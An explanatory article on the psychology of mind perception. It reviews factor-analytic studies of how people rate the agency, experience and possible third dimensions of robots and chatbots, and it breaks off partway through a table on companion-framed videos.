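# Is a third dimension needed to describe how people perceive the minds of robots and chatbots?

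## The two dimensions: agency and experience

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for judging which mental capacities another entity has, whether or not the judgment is correct. People judge the minds of friends, infants, dogs, God and machines. Someone whose robot vacuum cleaner is stuck under the sofa may say that it is trying to get back to its charger, but would not think that it was frightened. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a week in Lisbon assumes that it can keep track of a budget and compare hotels, and may see no contradiction in denying that a sixth round of changes bores it.

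The standard account builds on that split between doing and feeling, and describes perceived minds on two dimensions. *Agency* is the capacity to plan, decide, control oneself and act, and *experience* is the capacity to feel, from pain and hunger to joy and pride. But people also find robots and chatbots warm or cold, honest or deceitful, human-like or mechanical, and they credit some of them with a personality. One of these judgments might form a third dimension of perceived mind. They might also concern something other than mind, or be agency and experience in different words. The question is only about perception, since people can rate a robot high on experience even if it feels nothing.

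### How ratings become factors

The two dimensions came from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate a range of *targets* (a robot, a baby, a frog) on their capacity for hunger, pain, planning and memory. The researcher first calculates how strongly each pair of capacities correlates. If the targets rated capable of hunger are nearly always those rated capable of pain, the correlation between hunger and pain is close to 1. If a target's hunger rating doesn't help predict its planning rating, the correlation between those two is close to 0. Eighteen capacities give 153 such correlations. The researcher then uses factor analysis, or the closely related principal component analysis, to find a few underlying scores, called *factors*, that can reproduce nearly all of these correlations. A computer calculates the factors, and the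 researcher chooses a name for each after looking at which capacities belong to it.

A *loading* measures how strongly one item is tied to one factor, usually on a scale from -1 to 1. When the factors are uncorrelated, the loading is the item's correlation with the factor, and its square is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for. A factor on which an item loads .97 therefore accounts for about 94% of that item's variation. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2019) counts an item as also loading on a second factor once that loading reaches .316, because .316 squared is 10%. If an item loads .7 on two factors, each accounts for about half of its variation, so assigning the item to either one is somewhat arbitrary.

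### The 2007 survey

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested the assumption, which most earlier writers had left untested, that things differ only in how much mind they have. They put 13 characters on a website, each with a photo and a short description. Seven were living humans (a 7-week-old fetus, a 5-month-old infant, a 5-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent). The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot head built at MIT.

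A visitor to the site picked one of 24 surveys, 18 on mental capacities and six on personal judgments such as which character one likes more. Someone who picked the pain survey saw all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Respondents started roughly 3,400 surveys, and 2,040 people finished a total of 2,399, about 100 for each of the 24.

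The researchers then averaged the answers to give each character one score for each of the 18 capacities, and correlated the capacities across the 13 characters. Two factors passed their threshold for retention and together accounted for 97% of the variation, which is very high for questionnaire research. The averaging must explain much of this, because it removed disagreement between individuals before the analysis began. Later studies that factor-analysed individual ratings of robots on the same 18 capacities also found two factors, but these explained less of the variation. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), the two accounted for 43% and 19%. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026) got 57.8% for both together.

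Gray and colleagues reported in 2007 that experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, but these figures describe the factors before rotation. Rotation is a standard step in which the researcher turns the two axes, without changing the space they span, until each item lies as close as possible to one axis or the other. It changes how the variation is split between the factors but not the total. After rotation, the squared loadings add up to 8.7 for experience and 8.6 for agency, out of a possible 18 for the 18 items, so each factor accounts for a little under half of the variation. Readers have taken the 88/8 split to mean that people's perceptions of minds differ almost entirely along experience. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, describes agency as "a remote second" in the blog post *How Conscious Is Your Robot?* Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking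 people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey with 248 people and reported 42% for agency and 39% for experience after rotation. They noted the contrast with the original 88% and 8%, but most of it disappears when both studies use rotated figures.

Before rotation, the factor that accounts for 88% of the variation is close to a plain scale of how much mind a character has. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue that this scale is the only dimension. In four studies, students rated about 40 entities, from a rock to an adult human, and a single component accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation each time. The researchers used only 11 capacities across the four studies, and they acknowledge that a longer list might change the result. Still, a sceptic could question whether the 2007 numbers justify even a second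 dimension.

### Where the robot fell

The characters varied on both dimensions. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* reported at the time that respondents rated adults highest on both and the infant high on experience but low on agency. They saw God as having agency but hardly any experience, and the fetus and the man in the vegetative state as having little agency and middling experience. Weisman and colleagues describe the robot, Kismet, as very low on experience and middling on agency. Caplan, reading the published chart, puts Kismet at almost zero on experience, below the dead woman.

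That point is limited evidence because Kismet was the only robot among the 13 characters, and the survey included no chatbot. The analysis could find dimensions on which a robot differs from a frog or from God, but not dimensions on which robots differ from each other. The choice of items also put the robot at a disadvantage. Hunger had the highest loading on experience, and a robot's lack of hunger reveals little about how people see robots. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, raised this problem and had people rate targets between pairs of opposite words instead of asking about biological capacities. They again found two dimensions, "emotion" and "intelligence", that matched experience and agency, so the structure does not seem to depend on asking about biological capacities.

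Experiments with a single robot give better evidence that people judge the two dimensions separately in machines. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) showed people 12 seconds of video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Some saw its human-like face, and others saw the wires and electrical parts at its back. On a five-point scale, seeing the face raised ratings of experience from 1.30 to 1.71 but made no reliable difference to agency (2.00 from behind, 1.87 from the front). Shimoyama and colleagues changed ratings of both dimensions, in opposite directions, using a small edible gelatin robot. Their 1,094 participants watched two videos, one in which the robot conversed in words and one in which it answered with baby-like sounds. The talking version got higher ratings for agency and the babbling version got higher ratings for experience, a pattern that a single scale from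 less mind to more could not produce.

### The capacities in the middle

In the supporting material to the 2007 paper, Gray and colleagues give the loadings of all 18 capacities after rotation. The last column here is the loading on experience minus the loading on agency, and the rows run from the most experience-like capacity to the most agency-like:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency | Difference |
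|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 | .82 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | .62 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 | .48 |
| Pleasure | .85 | .51 | .34 |
| Rage | .78 | .58 | .20 |
| Desire | .76 | .64 | .12 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 | .07 |
| Embarrassment | .70 | .65 | .05 |
| Personality | .72 | .68 | .04 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 | .02 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 | .02 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 | -.05 |
| Communication | .66 | .74 | -.08 |
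| Planning | .55 | .82 | -.27 |
| Emotion recognition | .54 | .83 | -.29 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 | -.58 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 | -.58 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 | -.79 |

The researchers counted the first 11 items as experience and the last seven as agency. Hunger clearly belongs to experience and self-control to agency. But seven of the 18 items (personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment, joy, communication and thought) each have loadings on the two dimensions that differ by no more than .08, and the researchers assigned personality to experience on a difference of only .04. Malle makes the same criticism, and adds that among the items that load highest on agency, planning and self-control fit the label, but memory, morality and recognizing emotions fit it less obviously. His own studies led him to three dimensions.

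Morality, which the survey defined as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing", is clearly under agency in this table. Personality is the odder case. Respondents judged whether a character is capable of having traits that make it unique, not which traits it has, such as whether a chatbot is friendly or dull.

An item in the middle may draw on both dimensions, or it may belong to a further dimension that the analysis could not detect, because a single personality question can hardly form a factor on its own. The 2007 results support the first explanation. The squared loadings of personality add up to .98, so agency and experience together account for nearly all the differences in personality among the 13 characters. That leaves almost nothing for a third factor to explain, at least in a set of characters that ranges from a dead woman to God. The result might well be different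 for a set of 13 chatbots.

Perceived consciousness also seems to combine agency and experience. In *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, a study of 2,470 people in five countries, ratings of both predicted whether people saw AI as conscious. Experience was the stronger predictor for judgments about AI's consciousness now, and agency for judgments about its consciousness in the future.

The middle items also change dimension between studies. In the replication by Weisman and colleagues, personality, pride, embarrassment and rage all moved to agency. In the 2023 study of robots, personality returned to experience (.61 against .17), consciousness barely favored agency (.44 against .39), and morality, which was clearly agentic in 2007, loaded on experience (.56 against .22). For the edible robot, personality, consciousness and pride all came under agency. Some of this movement is to be expected,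 because small changes in the sample decide the label of a near-tie. Morality's move is harder to dismiss because it was not a near-tie. In the first experiment of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), morality even helped to form a third factor, which the researchers labeled "emotion understanding and morality". They then reran the analysis and forced it to produce two factors.

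### Moral agents and moral patients

The best argument for two dimensions over one comes from the six personal judgments. Four of them correlated with both dimensions (.38 to .72): how much people liked a character, wanted to save it from destruction, wanted to make it happy, and thought it had a soul. If respondents had made only these four judgments, a single scale of mind would have been enough.

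The two remaining judgments each correlated strongly with only one dimension. One survey asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated .82 with agency and only .22 with experience. Another asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connected this to an old distinction in philosophy. A *moral agent* can do right or wrong, a *moral patient* can have right or wrong done to it, and an ordinary adult is both. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) illustrates the distinction with a puppy, which people protect from harm but do not blame for injustice, and a corporation, which has responsibilities but few rights.

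These correlations also rest on only 13 characters, so a correlation of .22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -.4 to .7. The differences between .82 and .22 and between .85 and .26 were still statistically significant. The link between agency and punishment is also somewhat circular, because one item used to define agency is the ability to tell right from wrong, so it is unsurprising that people want to punish the characters who have it.

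Experiments on AI avoid the limitation of using a small number of characters, and they partly support the link between experience and moral patiency. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy*, described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient had a larger effect on moral consideration, while describing it as autonomous had a larger effect on perceived threat. However, people also saw a sentient AI as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people attribute surprisingly high moral agency to some AI systems, and identifies the relative importance of perceived experience as one way moral judgments of AIs differ from those of other entities.

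Shimoyama and colleagues had predicted that perceiving experience in the edible robot would make people feel guilty about eating it, or at least reluctant. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to eat one version than the other, but neither reluctance nor guilt was significantly related to how much mind they saw in it. They only imagined eating the robot, which was made of apple jelly and talked, and this may be too strange a task to provide much evidence about harm.

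## What a third dimension would have to show

The case for a third dimension of perceived mind rests on four premises. Each is also a test that a candidate such as warmth or honesty can pass or fail:

1. *Reduction:* the ratings do not reduce to agency and experience.
2. *Mind:* the ratings concern the target's mind, and not just its looks or how much people like it.
3. *Replication:* the factor reappears with other items, other targets and other samples of people.
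4. *Prediction:* the factor predicts responses to the target that agency and experience do not.

A judgment that passes the reduction test but fails the mind test could still matter a great deal for how people treat chatbots.

### Reduction

Suppose people rate 50 chatbots on honesty, agency and experience. If a researcher can work out each chatbot's honesty score almost exactly from its agency and experience scores, honesty is not a third dimension. It could count as one only if those scores can't predict a sizable share of the variation in honesty, and that share isn't just noise.

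Ratings on a third dimension can be correlated with agency and experience. When Pauketat and colleagues described AIs as autonomous or sentient, their general measure of mind perception correlated between .84 and .89 with a separate measure of perceived sentience, yet a factor analysis of the ratings still gave three dimensions and separated sentience from autonomy. Agency and experience also overlap with each other, so a critic who dismisses honesty because it overlaps with agency needs a reason not to dismiss agency because it overlaps with experience.

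A more serious objection is that a factor can pass this test because its items are near-synonyms. People who rate a chatbot as honest will also rate it as truthful and sincere. Malle notes that critics have raised this objection to personality research, where the items for extraversion include "outgoing", "sociable" and "gregarious". He replies that the items within each of his own dimensions differ in meaning and belong together because they serve a shared function. Planning and feeling obligations, for example, both help to regulate behavior. This reply does not apply to a factor made up of "honest", "truthful" and "sincere", because those items barely differ in meaning.

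### Mind

A *capacity rating* records how far people think something can do or feel a given thing, such as whether a chatbot can tell right from wrong. A *trait rating* records what they think it is like, such as whether the chatbot is honest. A high rating on one doesn't imply a high rating on the other. A con artist, for example, can tell right from wrong but is dishonest. Someone might call a pocket calculator completely honest because it is incapable of lying, so a high trait rating can even reflect the absence of a mind.

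Research on mind perception has mostly used capacity ratings. Malle included only items that fit the question "Is the agent capable of X?" and left out "personality" partly for that reason. Trait ratings are harder to separate from liking, which correlated with both dimensions in the survey by Gray and colleagues. If people rate a robot as warm, a researcher has to check that they are not simply reporting that they like it.

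Human-likeness raises the same problem for appearance. *Perceived AGI* (Cochinescu, 2026), a conceptual paper on why capable chatbots can still seem mindless, treats human-likeness and perceived mind as separate outcomes. Pauketat and colleagues call human-likeness a "nebulous and shifting" concept and suggest that some of its apparent effects come from the specific capacities that a human-like robot makes people think of.

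One could object that this test decides the matter by definition. If only capacity ratings count as perceptions of mind, then warmth, honesty and human-likeness are excluded before anyone collects data. Yet people may well think of character as part of a mind. Cochinescu proposes that users infer an inner life from four "stances", which include admitting uncertainty and being partial to a particular user. The paper reports no data and leaves the question of whether these stances reduce to agency and experience for a future factor analysis.

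Something can be evidence of a mind without being a dimension of mind. Shivering, for example, is evidence that someone feels cold, but it isn't a mental capacity. It seems fairest to consider trait ratings as candidates for a third dimension as long as they still track something about the target's inner life, such as its intentions, after the researcher has accounted for how the target looks and how much people like it.

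### Replication

Any single questionnaire can produce an odd factor, so Malle has more confidence in a dimension that reappears when the items and the sample change.

A dimension may be real for some targets and meaningless for others. Honesty could vary a lot among chatbots, which make statements, but not at all among frogs. Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025), in *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, asked 301 US adults to rate newborns, 9-month-olds and 5-year-olds on 60 capacities. They found four factors, including one for negative feelings and one for social connection. It would be strange to reject these factors because they don't appear when people rate objects such as staplers. Similarly, a dimension proposed in research on AI should reappear with new chatbots and new participants, but it needn't reappear with frogs. If it appears only with chatbots, the claim should be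 limited to how people perceive chatbots rather than minds in general.

### Prediction

Agency and experience already predict a good deal about how people respond to AI. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), visitors to places such as community fairs and a museum talked for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion the researchers had made in the app Replika. People who had credited AI with more agency beforehand saw more potential for an inspiring and fulfilling exchange with Jackie, while those who had credited it with more experience saw more potential for feeling in sync with it. A third dimension would have to improve on predictions like these. The usual test is to predict the response from agency and experience, then add the new rating and see whether the prediction gets better.

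Adding a third rating can improve a prediction even when it measures nothing new. Two bathroom scales, each off by a random amount, give a better estimate of someone's weight than one does. Ratings of agency are noisy too, so an honesty rating that was just a second noisy measure of agency would still improve the prediction. Researchers can reduce this problem by modeling the measurement error, or by running an experiment that changes perceived honesty without changing perceived agency or experience. They also have to choose outcomes that don't repeat the rating, as trust in a chatbot would repeat a rating of its trustworthiness.

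### How many factors to keep

Reduction and replication both depend on the number of factors, which depends on the rule used to count them. A factor analysis of 18 items can produce up to 18 factors, most of them tiny. A factor's *eigenvalue* measures its size in units of a single item's variation, so the 18 eigenvalues add up to 18. In the 2007 survey, the first two were 15.85 and 1.46.

The simplest rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a smaller factor accounts for less variation than a single item does. With many items, this rule keeps too many factors. Another method uses a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The line usually falls steeply and then flattens out, and the researcher keeps the factors that come before the line flattens. People can disagree about where the flat part begins.

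*Parallel analysis* compares the real data with random data. Even if no two items were related, some would correlate by chance in any one sample, and a few eigenvalues would exceed 1. The researcher shuffles each item's ratings among the participants, which destroys any real correlation, and calculates the eigenvalues again. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how large the first, second and third eigenvalues tend to be by chance. The researcher keeps the factors whose eigenvalues in the real data are at least as large as their counterparts in the shuffled data. Malle prefers this method, citing a 1986 comparison of five rules that ranked it best.

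The rules often disagree about the same data, as Malle's own samples illustrate:

| Malle's sample | People | Items | Eigenvalue rule and scree plot | Parallel analysis | Factors he kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 148 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Study 2 | 415 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Study 3a | 100 | 60 | 6 to 13 | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| Study 3b | 99 | 41 | 5 to 8 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Study 4, capacities a target has | 304 | 42 | 3 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
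| Study 4, capacities people want in a robot | 159 | 42 | 6 to 8 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, Malle overruled parallel analysis because he could not interpret the three factors it recommended, while five made sense to him. That may have been the right decision, but it means the number of dimensions depended partly on which solution he found easiest to name.

In 2017, Weisman and colleagues set a rule in advance for which factors to keep. A factor had to have an eigenvalue above 1, account for more than 5% of the variation, and be the strongest factor for at least one item. All four of their main studies gave three factors. When Weisman applied the same rule to the 2025 ratings of children, it gave two. On the same ratings, parallel analysis gave four factors, and a statistic that weighs a model's fit against its complexity gave eight.

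### A worked example

Suppose people rate a set of bots on six items in three pairs: "feels pain" and "feels joy"; "plans" and "reasons"; "is honest" and "keeps promises". The two items within each pair correlate .8. The clever bots in this set are mostly the honest ones, so the honesty items correlate .6 with the thinking items. All other correlations between items from different pairs are .2.

The eigenvalues are 3.22, 1.58, .60, .20, .20 and .20. Two are above 1, so the eigenvalue rule keeps two factors. The researcher would probably call one of them something like agency and report that honesty is part of it.

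Now the researcher adds enough clever but dishonest bots to lower the correlation between honesty and thinking from .6 to .2. The eigenvalues become 2.6, 1.4, 1.4, .2, .2 and .2, so three factors pass. Adding the bots produced the third factor without any change in the participants' idea of honesty.

The third eigenvalue can be calculated by hand. Two items that correlate .8 have a combined eigenvalue of 1 + .8 = 1.8. Subtracting twice the correlation between the honesty and thinking pairs gives the variation that separates them, which is 1.8 - 1.2 = .6 for the first set of bots and 1.8 - .4 = 1.4 for the second. The third factor therefore passes the cutoff of 1 whenever the correlation between honesty and thinking is below .4. In the first set, the factor falls below the cutoff but still accounts for 10% of the variation (.6 out of 6), so the data still contain a difference between honesty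 and thinking.

If the questionnaire for the second set of bots leaves out "keeps promises", only one honesty item remains, and the third factor's eigenvalue drops below 1. If the researcher instead keeps all six items but adds rocks, which score low on everything, and human adults, who score high on everything, the correlation between every pair of items might rise to .6, leaving only one factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

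| Targets and items | Eigenvalues | Factors above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clever bots are mostly honest | 3.22, 1.58, .60, .20, .20, .20 | 2 |
| Clever but dishonest bots added | 2.6, 1.4, 1.4, .2, .2, .2 | 3 |
| Same bots, without "keeps promises" | 2.32, 1.40, .88, .20, .20 | 2 |
| All six items, with rocks and human adults added | 4.2, .6, .6, .2, .2, .2 | 1 |

Parallel analysis would probably produce the same four counts if a few hundred people had each rated one target. Random data for six items would then have a largest eigenvalue of about 1.2 to 1.3.

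### Items, targets and tasks in real studies

Researchers make the same choices in practice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) began with the 40 capacities that Weisman used in 2017. After trying a longer list on eight people, the researchers concluded that it had too many items about sensing and feeling. They removed six, including pain, guilt and detecting odors, and added six that were mostly intellectual, such as "knowing things" and "having intelligence". These changes are sensible for studying a language model, but they leave fewer items that could form a factor for bodily feeling.

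The opposite happened in the 2025 research on children. With 60 items, the factor for negative feelings was weak: it accounted for 7% of the variation, and no item loaded on it above .46. For the next study, Weisman and colleagues chose five items to represent each of the four factors. Negative feelings then made up a quarter of the variation that the factors explained, and all five of its items loaded at .60 or higher. The researchers reasonably count this as a partial replication, since the items might have scattered but did not. However, the factor's size depended heavily on how many items they gave it.

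The choice of targets matters because a rating that never varies can't correlate with anything. If everyone gives a human adult the top score for seeing, planning and joy, the ratings can't show how those capacities are related. Weisman and colleagues chose a beetle and a robot for their 2017 studies because they expected people to disagree about both.

The number of factors can also depend on the task. When Weisman had people compare many characters on a single capacity, as in the 2007 study, but drew from all 40 capacities, the results again showed two factors, agency and experience. Three factors appeared only when each participant rated one or two targets on the whole list, so the longer list alone does not explain the difference.

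Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, offer an explanation based on two kinds of variation in ratings of minds. Targets differ from each other (most people credit a dog with more feeling than a robot), and people differ in how they rate the same target (some credit a robot with more feeling than others do). In samples of 157 and 150 people, the researchers found two dimensions in the differences between targets, in line with agency and experience, and three in the differences between people. A candidate third dimension might therefore fail the reduction test when a researcher compares chatbots, but pass it when the researcher compares different users' ratings of one chatbot. Researchers who claim to have found a third dimension should specify which comparison they made.

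### The case for fewer dimensions

Tzelios and colleagues took unusual care to avoid choosing the number of dimensions themselves. Their students rated every target on every capacity from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings across students. They then applied nine rules for counting dimensions. To check that the result did not depend on a few students, they drew 500 random samples from the same group, with repeats allowed, and applied every rule to each sample.

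All nine rules favored one dimension in two of the four studies, and eight did in the other two. In the first of those two, the remaining rule chose two dimensions in 326 of the 500 samples. In the second, it chose two dimensions in 216 samples, one in 191 and three in 93.

The fourth study is the best evidence for a single dimension over two. It used three capacities from the experience side (hunger, fear and pleasure) and three from the agency side (memory, self-control and morality), so two dimensions had a fair chance to appear. But the design still favored one, because the 43 targets ranged from rocks to human adults, as in the last row of the worked example. Having only six items also made it harder for a second dimension to pass. If one component accounts for 80% of the variation, it uses 4.8 of the six units, leaving 1.2 for the other five components.

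HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025), a review in a catalog of questionnaires for human–robot interaction research, rates the measure 62%. It faults the measure for having fewer than ten participants per item and for items that don't fully capture mind perception as the researchers define it. The first study had 37 students and nine capacities.

The single dimension also reveals little about differences between AI systems. The researchers collected their data before Weisman's 2017 paper, and the only AI assistant they included was Siri, which ranked sixth from the bottom, between a fertilized human egg and a virus.

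Parallel analysis would also retain only one dimension in the 2007 survey, but that would be weak evidence against a second. With 13 characters, at most 12 factors can have an eigenvalue above zero, and for 18 items those 12 average 1.5 even in random data. The second-largest would normally be well above that average, so the agency factor, at 1.46, would fail. But a very large first factor makes it harder for every later factor to pass. Experience accounted for 15.85 of the 18 units of variance before rotation, and the remaining 2.15 was too little for any second factor to do well.

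In *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, McMurtrie (2023) gave 181 people a scale of mental capacities and analyzed their ratings with principal axis factoring, which uses only the variation that items share. Several retention criteria led to a two-dimensional model, which McMurtrie takes as support for agency and experience. This is some evidence against a third dimension made up of capacities. However, neither McMurtrie's scale nor the 11 capacities in Tzelios's studies included warmth or honesty, so factor analysis could not have revealed a dimension of either.

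## Bodily sensation as separate from emotion

The first candidate for a third dimension comes from separating bodily sensations, such as hunger and pain, from emotions, such as joy and pride, which are usually grouped together as experience. Someone might think a companion robot can be proud of having helped, yet find it absurd that the robot could be hungry. If people regularly make this distinction, a single score for experience mixes two judgments, one about bodily feelings and one about social emotions such as pride and guilt.

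Weisman and colleagues proposed a distinction of this kind in 2017. They concluded that US adults divide mental life into three groups of capacities, and named the groups body, heart and mind.

### Four studies of 40 capacities

Weisman considers questions such as "What is consciousness?" too difficult for most people to answer (Stanford University, 2017), so the researchers asked about specific capacities. Participants saw a photo of something such as a beetle or Sony's small humanoid robot Qrio, and rated from 0 to 6 how capable it was of each of 40 things. The list had at least five items each for emotions, perception, bodily needs, thinking, agency and social abilities, so any of these could have formed its own factor.

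The same three factors appeared in all four studies. The last three columns show how much of the variation each accounted for after rotation:

| Study | People | What each person rated | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 | A beetle or a robot | 36% | 31% | 18% |
| 2 | 406 | A beetle or a robot | 35% | 28% | 19% |
| 3 | 200 | A beetle and a robot, side by side | 40% | 26% | 16% |
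| 4 | 431 | One of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult | 39% | 29% | 20% |

In the first study, hunger and pain loaded most strongly on body (.92 each), followed by tiredness and fear (.83 each). Embarrassment (.85), pride (.84), and love and guilt (.79 each) loaded on heart. Remembering things (.71), recognizing someone (.70) and sensing temperatures (.68) loaded on mind.

Agency did not form a factor in any of the studies. Free will loaded on the body factor, self-restraint and telling right from wrong on the heart factor, and working toward a goal on the mind factor. Weisman's proposal therefore replaces agency and experience rather than adding a third dimension to them. A more modest version would keep agency and split experience into bodily feeling and emotion.

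Participants rated the robot quite high on some of the mind items, such as seeing things and sensing temperatures. They rated it low on free will, a body item, and on telling right from wrong, a heart item. This complicates the usual summary that people see robots as low on experience and middling on agency, because seeing and sensing temperatures are experiences in the ordinary sense. The 2007 survey could not have found this because it had no items about perception.

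### Where the emotions belong

Malle doubts that the labels "body," "heart" and "mind" fit, pointing out that almost half of the items that load highly on "body" are basic emotions, such as fear, anger and calm. The emotions on "heart" are social, and that factor also includes moral capacities and self-restraint. Malle finds the label "mind" not specific enough for a factor that covers perception, memory, reasoning and communication.

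The loadings support this criticism:

| Capacity | Body, study 1 | Heart, study 1 | Body, study 4 | Heart, study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | .92 | -.01 | .84 | .11 |
| Experiencing pain | .92 | .09 | .86 | .14 |
| Experiencing fear | .83 | .26 | .83 | .20 |
| Getting angry | .60 | .55 | .68 | .46 |
| Feeling happy | .57 | .63 | .74 | .48 |
| Experiencing joy | .53 | .68 | .72 | .51 |
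| Feeling love | .39 | .79 | .65 | .56 |
| Experiencing pride | .29 | .84 | .43 | .74 |
| Experiencing guilt | .27 | .79 | .31 | .82 |
| Feeling embarrassed | .20 | .85 | .29 | .82 |
| Telling right from wrong | -.04 | .62 | .17 | .81 |

Fear groups with hunger and pain in both studies. Happiness, joy and love group more with heart when the only targets are a beetle and a robot, but more with body when the targets include dogs, dolphins and infants. This is probably because people think a dog or a baby can be happy and love someone, but don't think it can feel guilty. Including such targets makes ratings of happiness and love correlate more strongly with ratings of hunger.

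Guilt, embarrassment and telling right from wrong load on the heart factor whichever targets people rate. The division is therefore between feelings that people attribute to many animals and feelings that depend on moral standards or on other people's opinions, rather than between body and emotion. That makes "heart" partly a moral factor, and some of the evidence for it may instead be evidence that people judge moral capacities separately.

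A similar pattern appeared when Weisman asked people to compare characters on one of the 40 capacities at a time, the task that produces the dimensions of agency and experience. Joy, happiness and love grouped with hunger and pain under experience, while guilt, pride and embarrassment loaded slightly more on agency than on experience.

Another reason for caution about robots is that the body factor in the combined data may depend heavily on the contrast between an animal and a machine. For the first two studies, Weisman and colleagues had planned to analyze the ratings of the beetle and the robot separately, but they later decided that this would miss the differences between the two targets. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable division for each target was between emotion and perception, not between emotion and bodily sensation. In the combined data, "doing computations"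 had a loading of -.73 on the body factor, so people who thought their target could compute tended to deny that it could feel hunger or pain.

### Two factors or three for chatbots

Research on ChatGPT has mostly found two factors. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults used a scale of 1 to 100 to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states. An "experience" factor accounted for 45% of the variation and an "intelligence" factor for 19%. The average rating was 12 for the experience items and 59 for the intelligence items.

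The researchers took both dimensions and the 20 items from a survey of 300 US residents that Colombatto and Fleming published in 2024. In that survey, only a third of respondents ruled out any conscious experience in ChatGPT. Respondents who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also credited it more strongly with mental states that involve feeling.

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) also reports two factors, "thinking" and "experience", in ratings by 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but not above adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

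The 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues is weak evidence against a split between body and emotion. Its 20 items don't include hunger, pain, tiredness or nausea, so a factor for bodily needs could not have appeared. The items do include fear and pleasure, which belong to the body factor in Weisman's studies, but here both grouped with guilt, hope and admiration.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, did find three factors. In November 2024, they asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI how capable large language models are of 40 things, on a scale from 1 to 7. They called the factors cognitive, emotional and physiological:

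| Factor | Mean rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4.60 |
| Emotional | 1.75 |
| Physiological | 1.12 |

They chose the number of factors using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls when a model fits the data better and rises with every extra quantity it has to estimate. The model with the lowest score is preferred. A third factor brings 40 new loadings, one for each capacity, of which 38 are free to vary. In a sample of 470, each free loading adds about 6.15 points to the score, the natural logarithm of 470. A third factor would therefore lower the score only if it improved the fit by more than about 234 points.

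The researchers combined BIC with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the participants into five groups, fits the model to four of them and checks how well it describes the fifth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. Cross-validation guards against keeping a factor that reflects the quirks of a few participants. This combination is more demanding than counting eigenvalues above 1, and it makes the third factor unlikely to be random noise.

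### A factor at the bottom of the scale

People gave language models a mean rating of 1.12 on the physiological capacities, on a scale that starts at 1, so the ratings varied very little. Any rating above 1 was at least 2, which means at least 88% of the ratings were 1.

The ratings are good evidence that almost everyone agrees language models don't have bodily needs, but much weaker evidence that people treat bodily feeling as a separate dimension. Questions about bodily feeling can form their own factor simply because people rarely say yes to them.

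Suppose 2% of people say that a chatbot can get hungry, and 30% say that it can have intentions. Even if everyone in the 2% is also in the 30%, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed .22. But two capacities that the same 2% accept would correlate perfectly. Factor analysis can therefore group the rarest capacities together because they are rare, whether or not people see any connection between them. Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, since the same capacities will be rare in every group of participants.

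The changes to Weisman's list add to the difficulty because they left only hunger and tiredness from its five items for bodily needs. A factor with so few clear items is unstable, and it is unknown how this one would look if pain were included.

The emotional factor is also broader than its name suggests. It includes having intentions, thoughts and free will, which loaded on the body factor in Weisman's study of 21 entities. For language models, the three factors might be better described as capacities people think the models have, capacities that would require an inner life, and capacities that would require a body.

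### Machines, tools or companions

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on the same 470 people, which gives better evidence than the factor analysis alone. Before giving their ratings, about three quarters of the participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools for tasks such as summarizing text, and the third as companions. The companion video compared talking to a model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". The rest watched no video.

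The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings but not the physiological ones. In a separate paper on the same data, Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, sorted the 40 capacities by Weisman's categories instead. With that sorting, the video raised all three:

| Group of capacities | Companion video | Other participants |
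|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (Chen's factors) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
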